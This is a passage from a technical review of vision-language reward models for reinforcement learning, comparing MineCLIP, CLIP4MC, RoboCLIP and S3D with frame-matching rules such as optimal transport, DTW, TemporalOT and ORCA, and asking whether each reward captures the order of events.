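Attention's advantage comes almost entirely from the animal tasks, where its mean is 42%, compared with 2% for averaging. The two versions are about equal on the monster tasks, at 32% and 33%, and averaging is ahead on the creative tasks, at 83% to 65%.

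On the animal and monster tasks, the agents also received a reward for succeeding. Agents trained with that reward alone beat spiders 48% of the time, so MineCLIP accounts for only part of the success there. MineCLIP clearly helped on the animal tasks, where agents rewarded only for success almost never succeeded.

The creative results have a different weakness. Minecraft has no success check for these tasks, so Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP as the judge. Agents trained on that version's scores were therefore judged by their own reward model. This should favour them, yet the agents trained on the averaging version did better on three of the four tasks.

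### Agreement with human judges

Fan and colleagues also compared MineCLIP's success labels with human judgments. For each of the four creative tasks, human judges picked out 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories. The researchers averaged MineCLIP's scores over every step of a trajectory and labeled it a success if the average was above a threshold. They set the threshold by clustering the averages into a high group and a low one.

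The researchers later labelled 50 YouTube segments for each of five more complex tasks and tested the models on these and a set of unrelated clips. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's predicted successes that are correct with the share of real successes it detects.

| Task | Attention | Averaging | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents' trajectories* | | | |
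| Find Nether Portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find Ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig Hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay Carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| *YouTube segments* | | | |
| Build a Farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a Fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a House | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a Minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a Swimming Pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

On the simple tasks, averaging matches the human labels at least as well as attention does, which makes sense because a portal or a hole is visible in a single frame. On the complex tasks, attention does far better on houses, where averaging does worse than the original CLIP, but averaging does better by almost ten points on swimming pools. Houses and pools both take several steps to build, so a need for order does not explain the difference.

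The test also does not measure sensitivity to order. The judge has to decide whether a video shows someone building a house, not whether they built the walls before the roof. Even the attention version of MineCLIP would give nearly the same final score if two long stretches of a trajectory were swapped, because it averages its scores over all the steps and nearly every 16-frame window would be unchanged.

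### Other explanations for the gap

The gap between 83.5% and 0% on Hunt Cow is the strongest evidence that order matters. Three training runs are few, but the gap is much larger than the spread between runs.

A sense of order could plausibly help with hunting, but this explanation does not fit the other results well. Frames of an agent approaching a cow look like an agent backing away when played backwards. Averaging gives both the same score, which might matter when the cow keeps running off. However, sheep also flee, and the attention agent killed one in only 8% of episodes, while the gap is 58 points for milking a cow, which does not flee. An order-blind reward can also encourage approach, because the cow gets larger from one window to the next.

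In a second experiment with the attention version, Fan and colleagues changed the reward formula but kept the same model, with the same access to order. When the reward was the raw probability P, without subtracting the chance level, success fell from 83.5% to 0% on Hunt Cow and from 64.5% to 8.6% on Milk Cow. The Delta formula gave 0% and 7.6%. The 0% score for averaging is therefore weak evidence that its reward lacked information essential to hunting cows.

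The training method may magnify small differences between rewards. Besides ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned by imitating their own successful or unusually high-scoring attempts. A few early successes can then lead to a high success rate, while an agent without them has nothing useful to imitate. In the humanoid experiments with CLIP, a slightly better reward similarly raised the success rate for kneeling from 0% to 100%.

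Besides using order, the attention version can give some frames more influence than others, because its two transformer layers have trainable weights. If a cow appears in only four of the 16 frames, a plain average dilutes it with twelve frames of grass. Attention can concentrate on those four frames without using their order. In *A CLIP-Hitchhiker's Guide to Long Video Retrieval*, Bain, Nagrani and colleagues report that learned aggregators had rarely beaten plain averaging of CLIP frames. They got a significant improvement from a weighted average that ignores order but counts frames more when they match the query better.

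It is not certain that the attention version can use order. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues point out in *CAPE* that a transformer without position codes is also order-blind. Fan and colleagues write that the attention layers capture "more temporal information", but they do not mention position codes. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, describe CLIP4MC, a later model with the same design, whose transformer has a maximum sequence length of 32. Such a limit usually sets the size of a table of position codes, so the attention version of MineCLIP probably has them too.

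Shuffling the frames would show whether the trained model uses its position codes, but Fan and colleagues did not report such a test. It would need no new training, because MineDojo has released the trained weights of both versions. If scores hardly changed after shuffling, order could not explain the gap between the versions. If they did change, a third version, with attention layers but no position codes, would still be needed to separate the benefit of order from that of weighting frames.

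### High scores whenever the target is in view

CLIP4MC reports a more basic problem with MineCLIP. MineCLIP's score is about equally high whenever the creature or object named in the sentence is in view, whatever the agent is doing. This reward helps an agent find a cow but gives it little guidance on what to do next.

The first attempt at a fix, *CLIP4MC* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2023), added a second encoder to capture motion. This encoder took frames in pairs, some close together and some further apart, on the idea that the difference between two frames reveals the action. A sentence's score became the average of its similarity to the ordinary video embedding and its similarity to the motion embedding. Because each pair is ordered, this design could in principle tell approaching from backing away.

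The final version has no motion encoder. Jiang and colleagues instead made the score depend on how large the target appears, on the assumption that an agent usually has to get close to a target before it can do anything with it. They adapted MineCLIP to locate the named creature in each frame and drew a box around it. During training, if the box filled less than 2% of the image, they sometimes replaced the clip with an unrelated one while keeping its description. The probability of a swap was

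P_swap = 0.5 × max(1 − (box area) / (0.02 × image area), 0)

A cow that fills 1% of the image therefore leads to a swap a quarter of the time, and one that fills 2% or more never does. The model learns to give lower scores to distant targets. The researchers first tried giving clips with small targets less weight in training, but this did not work because the model still learned to separate matching from mismatched pairs.

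Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the training data, since the narration of many YouTube clips has little to do with what is on screen. They compared CLIP4MC with the released MineCLIP and with a MineCLIP trained on the cleaned data. On four tasks that involve chasing an animal, the average success rates were 36% for CLIP4MC, 20% for MineCLIP trained on the cleaned data and 10% for the released MineCLIP. On four easier tasks (milking, shearing and fighting each of two monsters), all three averaged between 74% and 79%.

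Agents trained with the released MineCLIP failed most clearly at killing chickens. They never killed one and tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because the sky earned a high reward. Jiang and colleagues blame the mismatched narration in the training data.

They also measured how closely each reward follows the apparent size of the cow over 5,000 steps of the cow hunt. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the released MineCLIP.

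The improvement came from the cow's size in the frame, which indicates how near it is. A single frame contains this cue, so a model that ignores the order of frames can use it as well as any other. The cue also works only for tasks with a visible target. Jiang and colleagues note that it cannot help with digging a hole, because there is no hole to measure until the agent has dug one.

### MineCLIP in later experiments

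Researchers still use MineCLIP as a baseline. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method on four Minecraft tasks. The next table shows the paper's MineCLIP results beside those of the two earlier studies. A dash marks a task that a study did not include.

| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 31 ± 9 |
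| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 20 ± 0 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 9 ± 8 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 | – |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 11 ± 9 |
| Combat Zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 57.4 ± 3.7 | – |

Hunting a cow, the best animal result in the original experiments, was among the worst in both later studies, while success at shearing a sheep rose from 12% to 73% in one of them. The set-ups differ in many ways. For instance, Jiang and colleagues used longer goal sentences and left out the self-imitation step, and Chen and colleagues tested each agent on only five episodes. The table shows that success depends at least as much on the training set-up as on the reward model. The difference between attention and averaging on Hunt Cow came from a single set-up and may not hold in another.

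In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MineCLIP did worse on all four tasks than a reward for success alone. The success-only reward reached 84% on spiders and 47% on shearing, while their own method reached 85% on spiders, 95% on milking, 70% on shearing and 52% on hunting a cow. They show a general vision-language model two frames from the agent's experience and ask which is closer to the goal. They use the answers to train two smaller networks, one that scores a single frame and one that compares the current frame with an earlier one. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs.

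The researchers also tested how often different models pick the better of two frames. On the Minecraft tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 76% to 82% of cases and MineCLIP in 39% to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a somewhat unfair test of MineCLIP, which learned from video clips. Chen and colleagues compared single frames because they considered vision-language models less reliable with several images or video. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they based that judgment on.

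A reward that compares two frames in order can depend on the direction of movement. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with RingWorld, where an agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. A score for single positions cannot capture this task, because it would have to rise with every step yet return to its starting value after a full lap. Agents with such a score failed, while agents rewarded by comparisons learned the task. However, the comparison covers only two moments a fixed number of steps apart, so it does not record which subgoals the agent completed before them.

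### How much of the game fits into 16 frames

MineCLIP's window is also short. Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, and MineRL, the software on which MineDojo builds, normally advances the game by one update per step of the agent. At that rate, 16 consecutive frames cover

16 / 20 = 0.8 seconds

of game time. The clips from which MineCLIP learned last 8 to 16 seconds, ten to twenty times as long. Their 16 frames are half a second to a second apart, while the agent's are a twentieth of a second apart. The attention version may have learned how a scene changes as a player crosses a field and then has to judge less than a single second of play.

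Over such a short time, much of the change on screen comes from the camera. The agents could turn by up to 60 degrees in one step, and early in training they often switched abruptly between actions. The resulting video was jerky, unlike the smooth footage of human players, and Fan and colleagues found that this made MineCLIP's rewards much worse. They added a penalty for abrupt changes of action, which smoothed the video but did not lengthen the window.

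Even short tasks do not fit into MineCLIP's window. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, milking episodes lasted up to 200 steps and hunting episodes up to 500, so the window covered 8% and 3% of a full-length episode.

One of MineDojo's programmatic tasks is "find material and craft a wooden sword", starting with nothing. The agent has to find a tree, break off wood, turn it into planks and sticks, build a crafting table and make the sword there. Breaking one block of wood by hand takes about three seconds, nearly four times the length of the window. Fan and colleagues expect the hardest task, defeating the game's final boss, to take an agent hundreds of thousands of steps, or hours of play.

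The rules of the game prevent the agent from making a wooden sword before it has wood, so this task does not test whether a reward captures order. Here, the window fails to provide credit for the early steps. A frame of someone hitting a tree may look nothing like "craft a wooden sword", so the agent could earn little for the step that all the others depend on.

"Milk a cow, then shear a sheep" would be a better test, because an agent with a bucket and shears can do the two tasks in either order. By the time it shears the sheep, the milking is no longer in the window, so the attention version's sense of order, if it has one, makes no difference.

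Taking every tenth frame would stretch the window to about eight seconds, closer to the length of the training clips. That might be long enough for a task involving a cow and a sheep standing side by side, but not for crafting a wooden sword. Skipping frames would also make fast events, such as a sword stroke, easy to miss.

Fan and colleagues suggest another way to handle long tasks, and they used the language model GPT-3 to write step-by-step instructions for some of them. For bringing a pig into the Nether, the world behind the portal, the steps were to find a pig, attach a lead to it, and take it through the portal. MineCLIP could score the agent against one instruction at a time, as when a designer switches the sentence given to CLIP, but the researchers did not test this. MineCLIP tends to give high scores when a target is merely in view, which would be a serious problem here because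 the agent could be given the next instruction as soon as it had looked at the pig.

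## RoboCLIP: one similarity score for a whole episode

A reward computed from the latest 16 frames cannot reflect a rinse that happened minutes earlier. RoboCLIP avoids this problem by scoring a video of the entire episode, which would show the cup being rinsed and shelved. In principle, its reward can therefore depend on the order of these events. Whether it does in practice depends on S3D, the video-text model that computes the score, and S3D's text encoder ignores the order of the words in an instruction.

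### From 128 images to one number

During an episode, RoboCLIP saves 128 images of the robot. It keeps 32 of them, the length of clip that S3D expects, and S3D turns these into a video embedding. The designer specifies the task with either a sentence or a single demonstration video, which S3D also embeds. Sontakke and colleagues pay the agent nothing until the last step, when it receives the dot product of the two embeddings:

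r = z_task · z_video

This is the cosine similarity without the division by the lengths of the two embeddings. The reward can therefore rise because the video embedding gets longer, even if its direction gets no closer to the task embedding's.

The agent learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It observes the simulator's state, and only the reward uses images. RoboCLIP computes its score from all 32 frames together, so the argument against sums of single-frame scores does not apply to it. But the agent gets only one score for the whole episode, so it has to find out by trial and error which actions led to it.

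Longer episodes also leave larger gaps between the 32 frames. In an episode of 2,000 steps, S3D would receive about one frame in every 62 and could miss a short event.

### Tasks and results

Sontakke and colleagues tested RoboCLIP on MetaWorld, the table-top benchmark from the MVR experiments, and on Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. Their main experiments covered three ways of specifying a task:

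| What specifies the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| A sentence | MetaWorld: close a drawer, close a door, press a button |
| A video of the robot doing the task | Franka Kitchen: move a kettle, open a hinged cabinet, open a sliding cabinet |
| A video of a person or an animated hand | MetaWorld: press a button, open a drawer, open a door |

The sentences describe what the simulation looks like, such as "robot closing black box" for closing the door. The researchers first checked S3D on a set of MetaWorld tasks, using ten videos of each. For a given task, S3D's scores followed the true reward most closely when it had the correct description. S3D had learned from videos of people, so this was a useful check that it could recognise objects in a robot simulation, but a model can tell a drawer from a button without using the order of frames.

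The baselines were GAIL and AIRL, which learn a reward from demonstrations. Both train a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and reward the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as the demonstrator's. Each received one demonstration as exact simulator states, which are more informative than images.

Sontakke and colleagues report that RoboCLIP's "zero-shot" performance, measured before any fine-tuning on the true task reward, was two to three times higher. However, after training for a fixed number of steps, they used the true reward to pick the best version of the agent. They acknowledge that this selection would be difficult outside a simulator.

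The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret. The experiments measured the benchmarks' own rewards, which credit partial progress, so twice the reward does not mean twice as many completed tasks. GAIL and AIRL normally need many demonstrations, and with only one, their agents in the kitchen generally did not interact with the target objects. The results show that RoboCLIP can get useful guidance from a single demonstration, but comparing it with these baselines does little to explain why it works.

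RoboCLIP's agents did not fully succeed on harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug and opening a tap. Fine-tuning them on one robot demonstration, including its actions, improved their rewards by about 200%.

### Copying the demonstrator's movements

In the kitchen, the agents also copied the demonstrator's way of moving. The demonstrator opened the sliding cabinet with a wide circular sweep, and the agent made a similar sweep, missed the cabinet the first time, and adjusted to reach the handle. The demonstration for the hinged cabinet included a twirl of the wrist. The agent missed that handle too, but used the twirl to push the door open near its hinge.

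Sontakke and colleagues conclude that S3D's embeddings encode motion even in scenes unlike its training videos. The agent's copying of the twirl suggests that the score depends on more than the final state of the cabinet. But the individual frames of a twirl show the wrist at unusual angles, so a score that averaged the frames and ignored their order could also favour an agent that passes through the same poses. Scoring the agent once against the demonstration played forwards and once against it played backwards would help to distinguish these explanations.

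### The comparison with CLIP on the last frame

To compare RoboCLIP with a single-frame reward, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with CLIP and used the similarity between the last image of each episode and a description of the task as the reward. This reward gave no useful signal, and the agent performed very poorly before fine-tuning. They suggest that the image embedding encodes which objects are present but contains no information about motion or task completion.

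The experiment does not isolate the effect of time. CLIP was trained on captioned images and S3D on narrated videos, and their architectures differ. CLIP was also given the goal as a sentence, whereas the best version of RoboCLIP in the same tests was given a demonstration video. The failure of one CLIP model is weak evidence against image rewards in general, given how much the kneeling results differed between CLIP models.

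For many of RoboCLIP's tasks, the last frame should also be enough to judge success. If CLIP cannot recognise a closed drawer in a simulated scene, more frames would not necessarily help.

Without changing the model or its training, giving S3D 32 copies of the last frame would show how much the earlier frames contribute, and shuffling the frames would show how much their order contributes. Sontakke and colleagues tested a randomly initialised S3D and found that several demonstrations worked less well than one, but they did not report a test with shuffled or reversed video.

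RoboCLIP's tasks could not show whether the reward needs to capture long-range order either, because each task is one short action. The kitchen environment would allow a better test, since a robot can move the kettle and then open the sliding cabinet, or do both in the opposite order, but each agent was trained on only one of these tasks.

### How S3D combines frames

*Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2017) introduced S3D. It builds on I3D, a network whose filters cover a small patch of the image over a few neighbouring moments. S3D splits most of these filters into two. The first detects patterns within each frame, and the second detects changes across neighbouring time steps, typically three. The second filter can respond to a drawer front moving towards the cabinet.

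Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, describe how S3D turns a clip into an embedding that one can compare with text. The layers of filters gradually reduce the 32 frames to four time steps. The model then averages over these steps and over the image, and a final linear layer produces 512 numbers. If h₁ to h₄ are the features of the four steps after averaging over the image, and W and b are the parameters of the last layer, then:

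z_video = W (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) / 4 + b

RoboCLIP takes the dot product of this with the task embedding. Every operation after the averaging is linear, so the reward is simply the average of four scores:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4, where sₖ = z_task · (W hₖ + b)

Rearranging the four scores does not change their average, so the order of events can affect the reward only if the earlier filters have encoded it in h₁ to h₄.

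Order is easy to detect in local motion, because a closing drawer and an opening drawer differ from one frame to the next, but it is harder to detect between separate events. Suppose the first half of the video shows the rinse and the second half shows the cup on the shelf. If each hₖ described only its own part of the video, swapping the halves would leave the reward unchanged. The reward can change only if a filter covers parts of both halves.

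The filters reach further in the upper layers. By the end, neighbouring time steps are eight frames apart, so a filter over three of them covers much of the clip. S3D could therefore learn to represent which of two distant events came first, unlike an average of CLIP embeddings, which ignores frame order. However, S3D's architecture makes this harder than detecting local motion, and its training would have to encourage it.

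Xie and colleagues tested how much such a network uses the direction of time. They trained I3D, from which S3D was derived, on videos in their normal order and then tested it on normal and reversed videos. They also tested I2D, a version without temporal filters.

| Model and dataset | Normal order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, Kinetics | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| I2D, Kinetics | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| I3D, Something-something | 45.8% | 15.2% |
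| I2D, Something-something | 34.4% | 35.2% |

Kinetics consists of YouTube clips of human activities, which I3D classified equally well forward and backward. Something-something has categories such as pushing an object from left to right and from right to left, and reversing its clips cut I3D's accuracy by two thirds. How much I3D relies on the direction of time therefore depends on what it has to learn. Xie and colleagues did not report this test for S3D. The Something-something clips also show single actions of two to six seconds, so the result does not show whether a model can recognize the order of events that are far apart in time.

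### What S3D learned from narrated videos

RoboCLIP uses a version of S3D trained on *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 136 million clips from 1.22 million narrated instructional videos on tasks such as cooking and repairs. The videos show many procedures whose steps must come in a certain order, but S3D was trained on clips of only 3.2 seconds, and few clips that short show two complete steps.

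Contrastive training then taught S3D to match each clip with its own narration rather than with those of other clips. As with MineCLIP, the clips usually show such different activities that the model can do this without using frame order.

Narrators also often describe a step before or after they show it, and about half the clips do not match the words spoken over them. Miech and colleagues therefore treated the five narrations nearest in time to each clip as possible matches. This made the model better at recognising actions and finding videos. But a neighbouring narration that describes the next step of a recipe also counts as a possible match, so training does little to stop the model from confusing the two steps.

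The text encoder has a stricter limit. It converts each word into a list of numbers without regard to the words around it. For every position in the list, it then keeps the largest value found in any of the words, and a final layer produces the embedding. A maximum does not depend on order. The following instructions contain the same words and therefore get exactly the same embedding:

- "rinse the cup then shelve the cup"
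- "shelve the cup then rinse the cup"

Any given video gets the same reward under both instructions, so RoboCLIP cannot distinguish these two goals when they are given as text, however good its video encoder is.

Miech and colleagues also tried text encoders that can use word order, but these did worse. In a test on cooking videos, the simple encoder put the right clip in the top ten for 35.0% of queries, compared with 26.7% for a transformer and 16.6% for an LSTM. The researchers believe matching the main keywords is usually enough. That makes sense for finding a clip, but the meaning of an instruction about order also depends on how the words are arranged.

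Specifying the goal with a demonstration video avoids the text encoder. But the demonstration's embedding is also an average over four time steps, so the dot product amounts to comparing each step of the attempt with each step of the demonstration and averaging the 16 results. Comparing the start of the attempt with the end of the demonstration therefore carries the same weight as comparing the two starts. Any information about order again has to come from the filters.

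Sontakke and colleagues also used this additive structure to modify a demonstration. They took the embedding of a video of a robot pushing a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". An agent trained with the result learned to close a drawer better than one trained with a sentence alone. This is a convenient way to replace an object in a demonstration, but it could not specify the order of events, because the embeddings of "rinse" and "shelve" have the same sum in either order.

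### RoboCLIP in later experiments

Other researchers have since used RoboCLIP as a baseline, and it has mostly performed poorly, but some of them changed the method. For example, Luo and colleagues replaced S3D with ViCLIP for the MVR comparison, so their results do not test the original model.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (*RL-VLM-F*, 2024) tested the text version of RoboCLIP on three MetaWorld tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. It did poorly on all three, though they note that RoboCLIP works best with a video demonstration, which they did not provide. They used the same learning algorithm and settings for every reward, and two authors worked on both papers, which makes a careless reproduction less likely.

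*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reused the same three tasks and added 20 household tasks in the ALFRED simulator. The paper found that the text version of RoboCLIP and single-frame CLIP scores both provided useful signals, but the agents' success often fluctuated during training. Each ALFRED scene had two instructions, and the environment made the agent complete the first before moving on to the second, so the reward did not need to express that order.

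Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a closer comparison with CLIP in *VLP*, using RoboCLIP's official code. They used each model's scores to choose the better of two 50-step stretches of robot behaviour, collected 100 such choices per task, and trained agents using those choices and a fixed set of recorded attempts. The table shows how often the agents succeeded and how often the choices agreed with the benchmark's own reward.

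| Task | RoboCLIP: success | CLIP: success | RoboCLIP: correct choices | CLIP: correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 56.4% | 62.9% | 46% | 53% |
| Close a door | 47.6% | 53.3% | 61% | 49% |
| Close a drawer | 73.0% | 63.4% | 43% | 66% |
| Close a tap | 62.1% | 60.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Open a window | 28.1% | 28.4% | 49% | 81% |
| *Average* | 53.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

The video model had no overall advantage. Sontakke and colleagues had reported good results with text on the first three tasks, but RoboCLIP's choices there were right half the time on average. Liu and colleagues tested it under different conditions, scoring short stretches instead of whole episodes and using shorter descriptions, such as "close drawer". The success rates are a poor guide to the quality of the rewards, because RoboCLIP's agent did best at closing the drawer, where most of the choices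 it learned from were wrong.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with the scores in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. When they followed RoboCLIP's procedure with demonstration videos, the rewards for different successful videos of the same MetaWorld task could differ by a factor of up to a thousand. RoboCLIP's use of the plain dot product may contribute to this, because it makes the reward depend on the lengths of the embeddings, but Gumbsch and colleagues did not test that explanation.

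Gumbsch and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 for each task, using clips from three demonstrations, before training any agents. The four tasks were placing a nut on a peg, closing a box with its lid, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and pulling a box with a stick. Agents trained with the true reward reached peak success rates of about 60% to 80%. Of the four existing model-based rewards they compared, two led to some success, but RoboCLIP and one other led to none.

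These failures make RoboCLIP a doubtful choice for ordered goals. They don't show that it can't distinguish the order of events, because each involves a single task with a visible end state. But even if S3D's output differs slightly depending on whether rinsing comes before or after shelving, that difference may be hard to detect among the much larger variations between successful videos.

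## Matching a demonstration frame by frame: optimal transport, time warping and ORCA

RoboCLIP relies on a video model to represent the order of events. Another approach compares single frames and builds the order into the rule that combines the comparisons. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several such rules, including one it introduces, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment). The rules need one demonstration video and no text. They all use the same image embeddings, so differences in their results come mainly from how they combine the comparisons.

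Suppose the agent's attempt has N frames and the demonstration has T, each of which counts as a subgoal. The distance between the embeddings of the agent's frame t and the demonstration's frame j is d(t, j). For tasks with a robot arm, the embeddings came from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity.

### Optimal transport ignores order

Optimal transport measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Here each of the agent's frames holds 1/N of the sand, and each demonstration frame must receive 1/T of it. A plan μ(t, j) states how much moves from frame t to frame j, and an algorithm finds the plan with the lowest total cost. The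 reward at step t is the negative of that frame's part of the cost:

r_t = −Σ_j d(t, j) × μ(t, j)

Every demonstration frame must receive its share, so the agent cannot do best by staying in one scene. If the demonstration shows a rinse and then a shelved cup, an agent that shows only the shelf has to match half its frames to the rinse, which greatly lowers its reward. Summing CLIP scores does not penalize the agent for staying in one scene.

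However, the total reward does not depend on the order of the agent's frames. Swapping two frames swaps two rows in the table of distances, and swapping the same rows of the plan gives the same total reward. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that should wait in one place and then move to another. An agent that moves there at once and then comes back gets the same total. In the counterexample by Huey and colleagues, an agent on a grid visits the subgoals in reverse and earns as much as one that visits them in the right order.

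This reward ignores the order of frames, but it is still non-Markov. Fu and colleagues point out that two attempts that begin with identical frames can earn different rewards for those frames, because the transport plan depends on the whole attempt.

### Time warping and TemporalOT

Dynamic time warping (DTW), long used in speech recognition, matches two sequences that run at different speeds. It pairs the first frames with each other and the last frames with each other, and in between the matching can pause or move forward but never go back. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) uses the DTW distance in its reward instead of optimal transport because the order of movements matters.

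TemporalOT, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps optimal transport but allows matches only between frames at similar points in time. It also averages the distances over a few consecutive frames to reduce noise. It assumes the agent moves at about the demonstrator's speed.

A small invented example shows where these rules fail. An agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells, moving at most one cell per step, and its attempt has eight frames. The demonstration has four frames, at cells 0, 1, 2 and 6, because the recording speeds up at the end. The distance between two frames is the number of cells between them. The table gives each rule's total cost, which counts each of the agent's frames once; lower is better. TemporalOT has the narrowest possible window, which assigns two of the agent's frames to each demonstration frame in turn.

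| Attempt | Cells | Optimal transport | DTW | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 6 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Direct, played backwards | 6 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 9 | 24 | 31 |
| Stops at cell 2 | 0 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Slow | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Optimal transport gives the direct attempt and its reversal the same cost, while the other two rules clearly penalise the reversal. But DTW lets any number of the agent's frames match the same demonstration frame, so waiting adds no cost. The agent that stops at cell 2 incurs a cost only in its last frame, which has to match cell 6, and its total cost is the same as that of the agent that reached the goal. Huey and colleagues found the same failure on their grid, where an agent stuck at the second subgoal earned as much under DTW as one that completed all of them.

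TemporalOT scores the slow attempt higher than the direct one, even though the slow attempt never reaches cell 6. The direct agent takes four steps to walk from cell 2 to cell 6, a stretch that the demonstration skips, and loses reward for the frames in between. The slow agent spends exactly two frames on each of the first three subgoals, as the rule requires. Huey and colleagues give a similar counterexample. In this corridor, the other two rules also score the slow attempt higher.

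### ORCA: coverage in the right order

ORCA first turns each distance into a number between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ × d(t, j))

Huey and colleagues treat P(t, j) as the probability that the agent is at subgoal j at step t. It is 1 when the frames match perfectly, and λ sets how fast it falls with distance. The coverage C(t, j) is then the probability that the agent has reached the first j subgoals in order by step t. It is the larger of two numbers:

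- C(t−1, j), the coverage from the previous step
- C(t, j−1) × P(t, j), which is high if the agent is at subgoal j now and has already covered the subgoals before it

For the first subgoal, C(t, 1) is simply the highest value of P(t, 1) so far. The reward is

r_t = C(t, T−1) × P(t, T)

where T is the last demonstration frame. Using C(t, T) instead would keep paying an agent that reached the final subgoal once and then left.

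Suppose a robot should rinse a cup, dry it and shelve it, and the demonstration has one frame for each. Let P be 1 when the agent's frame shows the same event as the demonstration frame and 0.2 when it does not. In the right order, the recursion gives:

| Agent's frame | C(t, 1): rinse | C(t, 2): dry | C(t, 3): shelve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rinse | 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
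| 2. Dry | max(1, 0.2) = 1 | max(0.2, 1 × 1) = 1 | max(0.04, 1 × 0.2) = 0.2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 3. Shelve | max(1, 0.2) = 1 | max(1, 1 × 0.2) = 1 | max(0.2, 1 × 1) = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

In the reversed order, it gives:

| Agent's frame | C(t, 1): rinse | C(t, 2): dry | C(t, 3): shelve | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shelve | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 |
| 2. Dry | max(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2 | max(0.04, 0.2 × 1) = 0.2 | max(0.04, 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
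| 3. Rinse | max(0.2, 1) = 1 | max(0.2, 1 × 0.2) = 0.2 | max(0.04, 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The attempt in the right order earns 1.24 in total, and the reversed attempt earns 0.12. The first frame of the reversed attempt matches the final subgoal perfectly but earns only 0.04 because the coverage of rinsing and drying is very low. ORCA also ranks the corridor attempts sensibly. With λ = 1, the direct attempt earns 2.57, the slow one 0.23, the one that stops 0.11 and the backwards one less than 0.01.

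Huey and colleagues prove that reaching a missing subgoal before the next one raises the reward, and so does moving towards the next subgoal instead of staying at the current one.

ORCA still cannot express every goal about order. Coverage never falls, so a robot that shelves the dirty cup, takes it down, rinses it, dries it and shelves it again earns the full reward at the end. A rule such as "never put a dirty cup on the shelf" would need a penalty that ORCA does not have.

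The agent also needs some record of the subgoals it has covered. In the robot-arm experiments, Huey and colleagues gave it only a rough substitute, the fraction of the episode that had passed.

### Results with normal and sped-up demonstrations

The main experiments used ten MetaWorld tasks, such as opening a door, pressing a button and pushing a bottle with a stick. Huey and colleagues tested each reward with demonstrations at normal speed and with versions that ran five to ten times faster after the first fifth. They counted the steps an agent spent in a successful state and divided by the demonstrator's count, so an agent that finishes sooner than the demonstrator can score above 1.

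The comparison also included RoboCLIP and a simple threshold tracker. The tracker rewards similarity to one demonstration frame at a time and moves to the next once the similarity passes 0.90, much like switching the sentence given to CLIP partway through a task. The version of ORCA with pretraining used the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training.

| Reward | Normal speed | Sped up |
|---|---|---|
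| ORCA with pretraining | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Threshold tracker | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| DTW | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| RoboCLIP | 0.05 | failed on all tasks |

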